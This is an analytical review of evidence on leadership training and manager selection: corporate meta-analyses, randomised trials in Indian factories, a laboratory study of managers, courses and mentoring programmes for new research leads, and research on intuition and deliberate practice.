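Companies try to teach leadership directly, whereas grant applicants mostly have to work out for themselves what to learn from a failure. Companies spend a large part of their training budgets on leadership, although few consider their own programmes highly effective. They also track each team's monthly output, which lets researchers run randomised trials of management training and estimate how much difference a single manager makes. Nearly all of this evidence is about getting a known job done through other people, so it applies mainly to the supervisory part of research leadership.

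### The largest review of leadership courses

*Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation* (Lacerenza, Reyes and colleagues, 2017) combined 335 employee samples, totaling 26,573 participants, and sorted the outcomes into four levels commonly used to evaluate training.

| Level | What it covers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | What participants thought of the course | 0.63 |
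| Learning | Changes in knowledge, skills and attitudes | 0.73 |
| Transfer | Behaviour and performance back at work | 0.82 |
| Results | Changes for subordinates and the organisation | 0.72 |

On a bell curve, an effect of 0.82 would put the average trainee ahead of about 79% of untrained people.

Programmes did better if their designers had first analysed what the trainees needed to learn, and if they included feedback, practice and several spaced sessions. QIC-WD's *Leadership Training* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, explains that these features didn't all help with the same outcomes. A needs analysis was associated with more learning and transfer to the job, but not with better results. Feedback was associated only with more transfer. Spaced sessions were associated with better transfer and results than a single block, but not with more learning. For programmes using only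 one teaching method, the evidence favoured practice over lectures or demonstrations.

These are comparisons between studies, and a company that analyses its needs probably also hires better instructors and supports its managers more afterwards. The comparisons suggest how to design a course but don't prove that adding any one feature would improve it.

### How far to trust the averages

A table in Lacerenza and colleagues' supplement gives the design of each study. About 208 of the 335 samples compared the same people before and after a course, without an untrained group. About 62 compared trained and untrained people only after the course, and 58 compared them both before and after. The table doesn't record whether people were randomly assigned, so a reader can't tell how many of the comparison groups were fair.

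Without an untrained group for comparison, researchers can't separate the effect of a course from the effects of everything else that changed. New supervisors improve with a few months in the job. Companies may also send people on a course after a period of poor performance, when they would probably have improved anyway.

The table only modestly supports the suspicion that weak designs inflated the averages. The median effect is about 0.42 for samples that compared people before and after training, 0.60 for those that compared groups only afterwards, and 0.39 for those that did both. But all three medians, and the overall median of about 0.45, are well below most of the headline figures. The published averages are probably higher partly because the statistical method corrects for unreliable measures, and partly because a few samples have enormous effects. One sample of nine people has an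 effect of 11.30, and one of 328 people has an effect of 8.09. A test that covers exactly what the course taught can produce such numbers, but they are too large to be real improvements in leadership.

Who rated the outcomes also matters. Trainees have a reason to think they have improved, and subordinates who know their boss took a course may look for a change. Lacerenza and colleagues didn't list the source of the ratings, or whether raters knew who had been trained, among the factors to compare, although an earlier meta-analysis had examined both.

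Publication bias is less of a worry than usual because about a third of the samples come from unpublished work. The data still omit studies that were never written up or never made available, so a company that quietly dropped a disappointing course would not appear.

The weakest results are for subordinates. QIC-WD reports that their outcomes improved by 8%, while organisational outcomes, such as productivity and finances, improved by 25%. These percentages seem to be shifts in percentile rank, which would correspond to about 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations. Subordinates' views are far from a perfect measure of leadership, but a team should notice if a course has improved how its leader treats them.

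*Leadership development* (Barends, Rousseau and colleagues, 2023), a newer review, is more cautious. It assessed 43 meta-analyses and controlled or long-term studies, and rated the average effect of training as moderate. Ratings by trainees, superiors, peers and subordinates gave broadly similar results, which eases the concern about self-ratings. The review cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which factual knowledge faded but gains in skills and behaviour lasted or grew. It also found that most leadership questionnaires had some technical weakness and that the financial return on training was unclear, especially for senior managers.

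Barends and colleagues also found that managers who already use good techniques gain less from a course than those who don't. This would matter for any programme that admits only people who already lead well.

### Trials that measured output

Field experiments avoid most of these problems by assigning training at random and measuring what teams produce. The best-known one took place in visibly disorganised textile factories near Mumbai. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* reports that checking and mending defective cloth took up 19% of the factories' labour.

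For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues randomly divided 17 firms, with 28 plants, into two groups in 2008. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At the 11 treatment firms, they then spent four more months, about 15 days a month per plant, helping managers introduce up to 38 standard practices. These included recording defects by type, reviewing the records daily and linking pay to performance.

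Quality defects fell by about half at the treated plants, and productivity rose by 17% within a year. The researchers estimated the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year. Managers had not been using the practices before, mainly because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports what the researchers found when they returned nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used considerably more of them than the comparison plants. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, though rarely to other firms. A manager's departure was one of the most common reasons for dropping a practice. Some of what the consultants taught evidently depended on particular people, even though the practices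 were routines that anyone could write down.

This is strong evidence that outsiders can improve how managers run a factory, although 17 firms is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that they can train judgment, because the consultants already knew which practices worked from years of use in European, American and Japanese factories, and spent months on site getting people to adopt them. Ordinary courses for very small businesses have done much less. *Managerial quality and worker productivity in developing countries* (Adhvaryu, 2018) cites a review of programmes in seven countries, most of which had no significant effect because the owners hardly changed how they worked.

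Trials at Shahi Exports, India's largest garment exporter, come closer to training personal skills. *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training* (Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham, 2023) describes a trial of a two-hour-a-week course in communication, time management and problem-solving for sewing workers. According to J-PAL's *Improving Productivity Through Soft Skills Training for Female Workers*, the researchers randomly chose 80 of 112 production lines, then chose trainees by lottery from the applicants on those lines. Productivity rose by 13.5%, and untrained workers on the same lines improved too. The trainees were not managers, but the trial shows that a short weekly course can improve how adults work together.

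### Who gains from training supervisors

Another trial at the same company is more useful here because it tested both training and selection. Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham (2023), in *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training*, designed a course for production-line supervisors in planning, communication, problem-solving and motivating workers. Before it began, they asked the supervisors' bosses to rank them by who should attend. They then randomly assigned places among supervisors with similar rankings, so they could measure the effect of training separately for those the company would normally have sent and those it would have left out.

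Teams whose supervisors had a place on the course became 7.3% more productive during the training and were still 5.8% more productive over the next six months. Teams of supervisors whom their bosses had ranked low became 12% more productive, while teams of highly recommended supervisors showed no significant gain.

The bosses had to cover for any supervisor who left and train the replacement, so they used the course to reward people they thought might quit. Among highly recommended supervisors, those with a place on the course were 22% less likely to quit than those without one. The difference among other supervisors was 3%. The bosses' separate ratings of each supervisor's skills identified people with weaknesses the course could address, so those ratings could have been used to allocate places better.

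If the company had run a normal pilot with the recommended supervisors, it would have found no improvement in productivity and probably cancelled a course that worked. The trial supports the view that people gain different amounts from the same training. It doesn't show that the most able supervisors gain least, because the bosses weren't nominating people for ability. However, *Training within Firms* (Diaz, Neyra-Nazarrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which voluntary training attracted the best employees, who benefited least from it.

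This is a problem for fellowships and courses that admit the strongest applicants. They may have excellent alumni and still be teaching the people with the least to learn. A new laboratory head who has never managed anyone might resemble the supervisors who gained from training, even if her research is excellent.

A larger trial is now under way in 53 of Shahi's factories, which employ about 1,200 supervisors. According to J-PAL's *Soft Skills Training for Supervisors to Boost Productivity and Worker Satisfaction*, some factories will receive a digital tool that both screens people for leadership skills and trains them where they are weak. Comparing these factories with the others will show whether the tool works, but because it combines screening and training, the comparison alone won't show which of them was responsible.

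### Isolating what a manager contributes

Managers usually inherit a team, and a good team can make a poor manager look talented. Companies also choose managers in ways that distort comparisons between them, for example by promoting their best salespeople. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* by choosing managers at random and giving each one several randomly assigned teams.

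The experiment had 555 participants, mostly students with an average age of 25, recruited at the University of Essex. Each of the 186 managers led four different teams of two workers, for about 15 minutes each. The team had to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was the lowest of its three subject scores, so extra work on a stronger subject didn't raise it. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team score, which didn't show which subject was lowest. To find out, the manager had to ask the workers, who could each see the score for their own subject.

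Everyone had already taken individual tests in the three subjects. The researchers used these to predict how well each team should do:

team score = a × manager's own skill + b × workers' skill + remainder

The remainder contains the manager's contribution along with luck, team chemistry and anything else the tests missed. With one team per manager, nobody could separate these. Averaging the remainders over four random teams cancels some of the luck, and what the manager contributes every time is left:

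manager's contribution = average remainder over the manager's four teams

Suppose Priya's teams finish 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations above their predicted scores. Her estimated contribution is 0.3, and the consistency of the results suggests that she improves her teams' performance. Tom's teams finish 1.1 above, 0.8 below, 0.6 above and 0.9 below. His estimated contribution is zero, but someone who saw only his first team's result would greatly overestimate it.

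Across the experiment, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was 0.28 when the manager's own problem-solving was included, about the same as the effect of a one-standard-deviation improvement in the workers' skills (0.27). An earlier version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), reported that good managers had about twice the impact of good workers, so the result depends on how the two are compared.

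Four teams per manager are enough to show that managers differ, but far too few to rate an individual manager reliably. By the study's estimates, only about a fifth of the variation in managers' four-team averages reflects real differences between managers. Rating an individual manager with 80% reliability would take nearly 70 teams.

### Which managers did well

Tests taken before the experiment best predicted who would manage well. Among the 90 managers chosen by lottery, a manager's contribution correlated 0.23 with economic decision-making and 0.22 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The decision-making test is a game about allocating workers to tasks, which rewards careful attention to numbers and an intuitive grasp of comparative advantage. The game resembles part of what managers did in the experiment, so some correlation is unsurprising.

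Personality, gender, age and years of work experience predicted very little. The participants had only two and a half years of work experience on average, so the lack of a link with experience is weak evidence that practice doesn't help.

These correlations are uncertain. With 90 managers, the figure of 0.23 is compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 0.42. Noise in the four-team averages also lowers this figure, so the correlation with a manager's true contribution could be around 0.5. But when Weidmann and colleagues looked only at the lottery managers, the difference between good and average ones was no longer statistically significant.

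The researchers also tested whether people who want to manage are good at it. Everyone rated how much they wanted the role from 1 to 10. In 20 randomly chosen sessions, the researchers made the people with the highest ratings managers, and in the other 19 they chose managers by lottery. Teams whose managers were chosen for wanting the role scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than the lottery teams, with a 95% interval from 0.27 lower to 0.02 higher. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers randomized whole sessions but calculated the interval as if each team were independent.

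It is therefore fairly clear that wanting the job was no great advantage, but less clear that it did harm. Overconfidence may explain the worse scores, since people who wanted to be in charge overrated their performance more than others did. Among the self-promoted managers, those who thought they had the best people skills were worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and tended to contribute less to their teams. Extraverts, risk-takers and men were the most eager to manage, which fits personality research on who ends up in leadership posts.

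Weidmann and colleagues estimate that choosing managers from the top third on the decision-making test, instead of giving the job to those who most want it, would improve the average manager by 0.7 standard deviations. This seems optimistic, because the top third on any test average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. By the breeders' formula, a correlation of 0.23 between test scores and managerial performance would then give a gain of 0.25 standard deviations over choosing managers at random. The rest of the estimated gain has to come from the disadvantage of self-promoted managers, which is uncertain, and from chance in a group of about 30.

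The managers' laboratory results were somewhat related to their careers. The researchers found LinkedIn career records for 73 of the managers. Those whose contribution had been one standard deviation higher received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. This is a striking result for a test consisting of an hour of puzzles, although the researchers counted some moves from a poorer to a richer country as promotions.

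They also studied grocery store managers at a South American retailer, who rotated between stores. They estimate that a manager one standard deviation better raises a store's annual sales by 25%, or $4.1 million. Part of that rise may be an artifact of the method, because they used the same sales data to identify the good managers. The company also chose who moved where, and only about 13% of the 225 managers they recruited worked in more than one store.

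Economic decision-making again predicted performance among 94 store managers, with an association of 0.19. Fluid intelligence did not, although in the laboratory it had done about as well as decision-making. A selection test that works for one kind of management may therefore fail for another, which is a reason to be careful about using any of these tests to select scientists.

The gains from selection and training are hard to compare, because the estimate for selection comes from a simulation about shops and the one for training from a trial in garment factories. Filling a vacancy from the top third of existing store managers on the decision-making test would raise sales by an estimated 4.6%, while the supervisors' course raised productivity by 5.8% over the following six months. Neither approach is obviously the better investment, and a company could use both.

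Good managers in the laboratory also matched workers to the problems each was best at, and their teams solved problems faster. These managers were about half as likely to end with a worker on a subject that could no longer raise the team's score. A manager could learn in a minute to ask workers for their scores, so a skill that selection tests predict may also be easy to teach. The researchers could have tested this by training a random half of the managers to ask, but they didn't.

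### What carries over to research groups

Much of this probably applies to supervising researchers. A research lead also has to match people to tasks, notice when a student is perfecting an analysis the project no longer needs, and keep people motivated through dull work. New leads often have little practice at any of this. The trials give good reason to think a well-designed course with practice, feedback and several sessions could help them, especially those who start out weak.

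The case is much weaker for choosing research problems, which none of these studies measured. Managers at Essex knew exactly how the researchers would score their teams, and garment supervisors knew what they had to produce, whereas a research lead has to decide what is worth producing. The textile consultants could teach 38 practices that had already worked in other factories, but nobody has a comparable list for choosing a research agenda. Skill at allocating people when the payoffs are known might help a lead divide a budget between projects, but only after the lead has judged how promising each project is.

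The findings about people who want the job are also hard to apply to research. Research leads nearly always put themselves forward by applying for a grant or a post, so a funder might do well to approach able people who haven't applied. But keen managers could not benefit from persistence in a two-hour session, and persistence matters more over years of research.

Even the method would be difficult to copy, because reliable scores would take dozens of teams per manager even in a short task, and research leads choose major problems far too rarely for that. Supervision would be easier to study. Some doctoral programmes have new students spend a few months in each of several laboratories before they choose one. If a programme assigned these rotations at random, it could track students' progress under each PI to find out who supervises well, regardless of the merits of the problems they work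 on.

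## Courses and mentoring for new heads of laboratories

Most new heads of laboratories have spent years learning to do research and very little time learning to run a group. Tregoning and McDermott (2020) describe the change in *Ten Simple Rules to becoming a principal investigator* as "moving from doing someone else's research to getting other people to do yours", and they think it draws on few of the skills people learn at the bench. Several organisations now run courses for new principal investigators, and two research teams have tested related mentoring programmes with random assignment.

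### How little preparation new PIs get

*A survey of new PIs in the UK* (Acton, Bell and colleagues, 2019) covered 365 people who had started their own groups between 2012 and 2018, mostly in the life sciences. On average, they started seven years after their doctorate, at age 34. More than a third had needed to win a major grant or fellowship to take up the post, so a panel had already judged their research plans. Almost a quarter felt they had no mentorship in the new job.

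*The need for sustainable leadership in academia*, by Haage, Voss and colleagues, cites an earlier survey in which 60% of 233 British professors said they owed their appointment to their research record alone. In the paper's own survey, 73% of academics in Germany who held a leading position felt badly prepared for it (the paper's summary gives 64%). But 59% of the 368 academics said they were in a leading position, and only 16% were group leaders or professors, so most of these "leaders" must have been postdocs, doctoral students and others who supervised somebody junior. Among leaders outside academia, 52% also felt badly prepared.

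In 2018 the journal Nature surveyed more than 3,200 scientists about life in their laboratories. According to MIT CSAIL's *Values-Based Leadership*, two thirds of laboratory heads had received no training in managing people or running a laboratory within the past year, though most were open to it. Among those who had received training, people who found it useful outnumbered those who did not by five to one, Nature's Baker told the radio station CAI (2018). *Profiling leadership*, a much smaller survey of biologists, found that 31 group leaders (94%) had no formal training for leading their group.

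Nature found that heads of laboratories viewed their groups much more positively than many of their staff did, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Some hard numbers on science's leadership problems*. This is a good reason to distrust any evaluation in which laboratory heads rate themselves.

These surveys show that training is scarce and that many people want it, but not that it would help. They are also mostly about managing people. A new PI might wrongly feel ready to choose research problems.

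### What the courses cover

EMBO, the European life-science organisation, runs a four-day course near Heidelberg called *Laboratory Leadership for Group Leaders (and equivalent)*. Its sessions total about 25 hours.

On the first day, participants work out what good leadership is, analyse the roles they play each day, and argue about expectations from the viewpoints of laboratory members, PIs and institute directors. They also start on personality, and continue the next morning with the Enneagram, which sorts people into nine personality types. It has much weaker scientific support than the traits studied in research on who becomes a leader. The rest of the second day covers values, motivation, giving feedback and practising difficult conversations. On the third day, participants work through a real conflict from someone's laboratory and learn to coach in a three-hour session, the longest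 of the course. The last day covers how teams develop, delegation, getting people to solve their own simple problems, and hiring.

In the 90-minute hiring session, participants learn a structured interview that produces comparable information on every candidate, so even a course meant to train leaders spends some of its time on selection. No session deals with choosing research problems. The closest is a 45-minute session on delegation, in which participants also consider how they prioritise their own work.

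The workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York is similar. Science Management Associates' *Leadership in Bioscience* (2016) schedules it from Friday afternoon to Monday lunchtime. Each participant brings a one-page account of a management problem they have faced, and the group spends about six and a half hours analysing these cases. One morning covers negotiation, another covers running scientific meetings, and a third covers setting goals and giving feedback. Participants also pitch their institution, department or group to the others and hear what came across badly. The pitch gives a research lead useful practice in presenting a direction, but the direction has already been chosen.

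The Burroughs Wellcome Fund and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two American funders of biomedical research, held courses for new investigators in 2002 and 2005 and turned them into a book, *Making the Right Moves* (2006). The book covers a wider range of topics than the other two programmes. Sanaei's post of the same name lists chapters on negotiating a faculty position, planning for tenure, staffing, mentoring, managing time and projects, and keeping data and notebooks. Planning for tenure is closer to a research decision than anything in the other two programmes, because a new PI has to consider which projects can produce results before the review. The funders also published *Training Scientists to Make the Right Moves*, a guide to running such courses, with advice on evaluating them.

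The EMBO and Cold Spring Harbor courses both rely on practice, feedback and participants' own cases, which were associated with better results in the large review of company training. But both courses run in a single block, and spaced sessions did better in that review.

### Evaluations of leadership courses

Participants tend to like these courses. In The Cancer Researcher's *Stimulating and inspiring* (2026), one researcher calls an EMBO workshop held in September 2025 among the best professional experiences of their life. *Empowering future leaders in cancer research*, by Bastiancich, Caffarel and Papaccio, reports that participants in a 22-hour online version in 2024 later set up their own support network. The network is the more interesting result because it could keep helping people after they have forgotten the models of conflict and motivation. Neither account includes a comparison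 group.

*Next Generation Leaders Programme* (Kingsley-Smith, Short and colleagues, 2022) evaluated an eight-month course for 26 biomedical researchers at one centre. Participants rated their own leadership before and after the course, and afterwards also re-rated their starting ability. The study had no comparison group and was too small to detect anything but a large change. Haage and colleagues cite more encouraging work, including programmes in Pakistan and New Zealand that raised leaders' self-confidence and an Australian programme for early-career researchers that reported gains in research productivity. Self-confidence is a poor substitute for judgment, though, and overconfidence was, if anything, a handicap among the student managers at Essex.

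The clearest negative result comes from a Danish study, *Combining a leadership course and multi-source feedback has no effect on leadership*. The participants were in charge of postgraduate medical education in their departments. They attended two three-day residential modules and a follow-up day over six months, and received feedback from several groups of people around them. They also had to write a five-year plan for all their department's training programmes, which is a little like setting a research agenda. Their leadership skills improved no more than those of a control group.

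This result casts some doubt on the usual advice on course design. The organisers did nearly everything the reviews of company training recommend. They first studied what participants needed to learn, then spaced the sessions, used feedback and set tasks from the participants' real jobs. But running medical education is a different job from running a laboratory, so the course may have failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to PIs.

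### A trial of training for research mentors

Pfund and colleagues (2014) ran a much stronger test in *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*. They contacted 1,261 faculty members at 16 academic health centres in the United States and Puerto Rico, of whom 229 were ineligible. About 27% of the rest (283) took part, each with one of the researchers they mentored. The team randomized mentors within each site, assigning 144 in total to eight hours of training and 139 to none.

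The trained mentors usually met for four two-hour sessions, where they discussed case studies and made plans for their own mentoring. The sessions covered six skills: communicating, agreeing on expectations, assessing how well a mentee understands research, dealing with diversity, encouraging independence and helping with the mentee's career. Attendance was good, with 94% taking part and most of those completing all eight hours. The researchers interviewed 98% of both mentors and mentees again three months after the training.

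The main outcome was how mentors rated their own skill on 26 items, from 1 (not at all skilled) to 7 (extremely skilled). The average rating rose by 0.40 points among trained mentors and 0.18 among untrained ones. The training therefore accounts for a gain of 0.22, just over half of what the researchers would have credited to it without a control group.

Trained mentors improved significantly more than untrained ones in communication, expectations and career development. The difference could easily have been due to chance in assessing understanding and encouraging independence, the two skills closest to passing on research judgment.

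Three months later the mentors also re-rated how good they had been at the start. By this measure, trained mentors had improved by 0.70 and untrained ones by 0.20. The larger gain came from trained mentors rating their starting ability lower than they had at first. Perhaps the course had taught them what good mentoring involves, or they may have wanted to see an improvement after giving up eight hours.

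The mentees' ratings are more useful, because 93% of mentees still didn't know which group their mentor was in. When they rated their mentors before and after, the two groups did not differ significantly. When they looked back and rated the change, mentees of trained mentors reported an improvement of 0.35 points, and the others reported 0.16. Errors of memory should have affected both groups equally, so this is reasonable evidence of a small real change.

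The interviews fit that reading. Among trained mentors, 87% said they had changed at least one thing they did, compared with 42% of untrained mentors. The difference was smaller among mentees. Of those with trained mentors, 68% had noticed at least one improvement, compared with 57% of the others. The difference was larger for two or more improvements, at 44% and 24%.

Eight hours of discussion seems to have made experienced scientists slightly better supervisors for at least three months. The participants were not new PIs; their average age was 50, they had been mentoring for about 15 years, and only 12% were assistant professors. Beginners might gain more, as the weaker supervisors did in the Indian garment factories, or they might gain less if the discussions only help people who have a lot of experience to discuss. Pfund and colleagues could not follow the mentees for long enough to see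 whether they won more grants or published more.

A later trial of how to deliver such training, *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence* (2019), supports teaching mentors either entirely online or online first and then in person. Online teaching would make it cheaper to reach new PIs, whose departments may have only one or two at a time.

### A mentoring workshop for economists

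The other trial followed people for much longer. The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women set up the CeMENT workshop for female assistant professors of economics at research-focused institutions. More women applied than it could take, so the organisers grouped applicants by research area and drew places by lot. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) traced 365 applicants from the six workshops held between 2004 and 2014, of whom 202 had won a place in the original draw.

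Each workshop lasted two days. Participants worked in groups of four or five with one or two senior economists from their field. Everyone circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand and got about an hour of comments on it. The senior economists also held panels on publishing, grants, becoming known in the profession, teaching, tenure and work-life balance.

One complication is that 42 of the 163 women who lost the draw applied again, and 28 of them got in. Simply comparing attenders with non-attenders would bring back the selection effect that the lottery had removed, because the most persistent women would have moved into the treated group. Ginther and colleagues instead compared the groups as first drawn and scaled up the difference:

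effect of attending = difference in outcomes between lottery groups / difference in their attendance rates

All the winners count as having attended, compared with 28 of the 163 losers (17%), so the attendance rates differ by about 83 percentage points. If winners were 9 percentage points more likely to hold some kind of job, attending would have raised that chance by about 11 points (9 / 0.83).

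The outcomes date from autumn 2018, four to fourteen years after the workshops. The margins below are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average for all women | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11 percentage points (±11) |
| Tenured or tenure-track job in a top-100 institution | 28% | +16 points (±11) |
| Tenure anywhere | 55% | −5 points (±12) |
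| Tenure in a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 points (±8) |
| Tenure in an unranked institution | 19% | −12 points (±10) |
| Job outside academia | 23% | −10 points (±10) |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 (±1.2) |
| Publications in the five leading journals before tenure | 0.32 | +0.22 (±0.20) |
| Federal research grants before tenure | 0.27 | +0.15 (±0.18) |

These effects are large for a two-day workshop, but most of the intervals reach nearly to zero. The workshop didn't detectably raise women's chances of getting tenure somewhere. It seems to have moved women from unranked institutions to highly ranked ones and kept more of them in academic jobs.

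Some of the women who stayed in academic jobs had not yet faced a tenure decision. Attending raised the share in tenured or tenure-track jobs by 11 points but lowered the share with tenure by 5 points, so it must have raised the share on the tenure track without tenure by about 16 points. Highly ranked departments might take longer to decide, in which case many of these women will get tenure later. If these women don't get tenure, the effect on staying in academia will shrink.

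Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* that five years after the programme's first workshop, participants had three more publications and 0.4 more federal grants than the women not selected in the draw. Estimates from all six workshops are about half as large or smaller. These later figures count only work before tenure, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but early results from one small cohort often turn out to be too large.

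The published check that the groups started out alike found no significant differences, but it doesn't seem to test the lottery itself. Its percentages fit groups of 230 and 135, the numbers of women who eventually attended and who never did, rather than the 202 and 163 of the original draw.

### What the workshop may have changed

Random assignment makes it fairly likely that the CeMENT workshop affected participants' careers, but it can't show whether the effect came from better judgment, useful contacts or knowledge of how the system works.

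Ginther and colleagues tried to find out by comparing women with the same number of publications and grants. The estimated effect on tenure then fell from 6.9 to 3.8 percentage points for top-30 institutions and from 9.3 to 6.2 for top-50 institutions. They suggest that role models, networks and information about the system may explain the rest, but neither remaining effect differs significantly from zero. Their adjustment also counted papers regardless of where they appeared, so if participants wrote better papers, the unexplained remainder would include that improvement.

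The mix of journals is slight evidence that they did write better papers. Publications in the five leading journals rose by about two thirds of the average, while those in the lower two tiers rose by only a fifth. This pattern could arise if they had learned to choose more important problems, but also if they had learned to frame papers for leading journals, or had simply heard from a senior colleague that their departments would count little else. The estimate for the leading journals is also so uncertain that the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3 times the average.

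An hour of comments on one paper doesn't seem like enough to teach anyone to choose problems, because researchers get feedback on those choices so slowly. A senior economist could easily use that hour to persuade a participant to drop a weak project and finish a strong one. The participant's record would improve because she had relied on the economist's judgment, and she might need to rely on it again for her next project.

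A PI with good contacts could make better decisions by asking for advice, even if her own judgment had not improved. The organisers designed the workshops to create lasting relationships, and Ginther and colleagues know of many participants who kept in touch and advised one another for years. These relationships would help explain how a two-day workshop could have effects a decade later. For a funder, it may not matter much whether a PI has good judgment or knows whom to ask, as long as she can keep getting advice. The difference matters more in a new field, where there may be few experienced people to ask.

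The results may not apply to heads of laboratories in general. The applicants were women, and Ginther and colleagues describe economics as a profession where women have less access to mentors and networks, so a workshop that supplied both could have been unusually effective. Most economists don't run a laboratory, and CeMENT had no session on managing a research group.

### Courses in designing research programmes

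In the two trials, training mentors slightly improved supervision, and CeMENT improved publication records and some career outcomes. Neither trial measured how participants chose research problems. A few newer courses at least cover that choice.

Brains is an accelerator run by Speculative Technologies, a non-profit research laboratory. It prepares scientists to lead coordinated research programmes, projects too large or too dependent on engineering for one academic laboratory but too uncertain for a start-up. The model comes from DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme managers choose a technical goal and fund several teams to reach it. Fellows learn to develop a programme, manage scientific teams and, especially, pitch to funders and employers. They leave with a two-page proposal and a presentation.

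*Science Accelerator, Big if True* describes the Big if True Science Accelerator as a 15-week part-time programme in which former DARPA programme managers mentor each participant individually while they refine an idea, design a programme around it and prepare to pitch it. This is much closer to practising research-leadership judgment than a session on delegation, because participants have to commit to an agenda on paper and people who have run such programmes tell them what is wrong with it. But the feedback is still an opinion about a plan, and participants get it years before anyone can know whether the plan was good.

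Speculative Technologies judges Brains by how many fellows are leading a coordinated research programme two years after finishing. The first cohort reached that point in spring 2026, and the second will in May 2027. This measure has the same weakness as the twin studies of managers, because it counts who holds a post. Pitching is a large part of the curriculum, so a fellow could get the post by learning to pitch the same idea more persuasively.

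Selection makes the measure even harder to interpret. Brains gets about 100 applications a year and starts each cohort with 16 people. If its selection had a validity of 0.5, the fellows would begin, on average, about 0.9 standard deviations ahead of the people it turned down. Five of the first 16 dropped out, as did one of the second 16, and counting only those who finished would make the course look even more effective. The fellows of the Big if True accelerator are also experienced. Renaissance Philanthropy's *BiTS Fellows* includes a physicist who has been a professor at Oxford since 2015, and most of what he does next should not be credited to a 15-week course.

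Speculative Technologies knows its sample is small and has asked for an interim evaluation, in which a student would interview at least half the fellows and estimate the programme's effect. Interviews can show which sessions fellows found useful, but not what they would have done without the course.

The organisation already keeps better material for studying judgment, namely the fellows' successive drafts and the proposals of applicants it didn't select. Experienced programme managers could rate first and final drafts without knowing which was which, judging separately whether the problem was worth solving and whether the proposal was well written. If only the writing improved, the course would mainly be teaching people to pitch. Anyone might improve a proposal by working on it for four months, so the organisers could draw some places by lot and ask the finalists who miss out to revise their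 proposals too. Detecting a training effect of 0.3 standard deviations would require 175 people per group. With 16 fellows a year, Brains alone would need about eleven years to reach that number, so several accelerators would have to run the same test together.

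## How forecasters and language models were trained to judge better

The accelerators that teach scientists to design research programmes can give them expert opinions on a plan but can't show them its results. Political forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and language models can learn from existing publishing records. Researchers can therefore measure whether training improved the judgment of either group, though neither had to set a research agenda.

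### When intuition can be learned

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often professionals' intuitions mislead them, while Gary Klein studied people with very good intuitions, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) compares their views and finds that they mostly agree. Both men see intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something the person has already learned. Reliable intuition therefore requires cues that predict the outcome and enough practice with good feedback to learn them.

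Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then built a course for new nurses around those cues. The course spread widely, which doesn't prove that it worked, but the project shows that researchers can sometimes turn an expert's unspoken judgment into something others can study.

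Other environments offer much less to learn. Traders can't use public information to predict how a share will do, because the price already reflects it. Kahneman and Klein say much the same about long-term political forecasting, because Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Choosing research problems probably lies in between. A string of failures on neighbouring problems is a real warning sign, but a researcher may need decades to see enough cases to learn how seriously to take it.

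People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. A research lead can make a similar mistake by giving a favourite project the best student and most of the money. If the project then succeeds, the lead becomes surer of their intuition, though the student and the money may explain the success.

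People are often better at some parts of a job than others. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A PI could have excellent intuition about experiments, where results come quickly, and poor intuition about which problems to take up. The PI might not notice the difference, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school had shown that the assessments were nearly worthless.

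Both men write that, besides practice, "talent surely matters". They point out that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own but could recognise as sound once someone led them through the position. If research is similar, a group could benefit from one person who finds good problems and several who can only recognise them.

### How much practice explains

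The psychologist Anders Ericsson gave practice a much larger role. In 1993 he and his colleagues compared violinists at three levels of skill. By the age of 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve performance. The good violinists had averaged about 7,800 hours and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson's group argued that differences in practice could explain exceptional performance without assuming that innate talent is scarce.

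*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested that claim by combining 88 studies that had 11,135 participants in total. Practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. It also explained more in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency (4%), which fits Kahneman and Klein's account.

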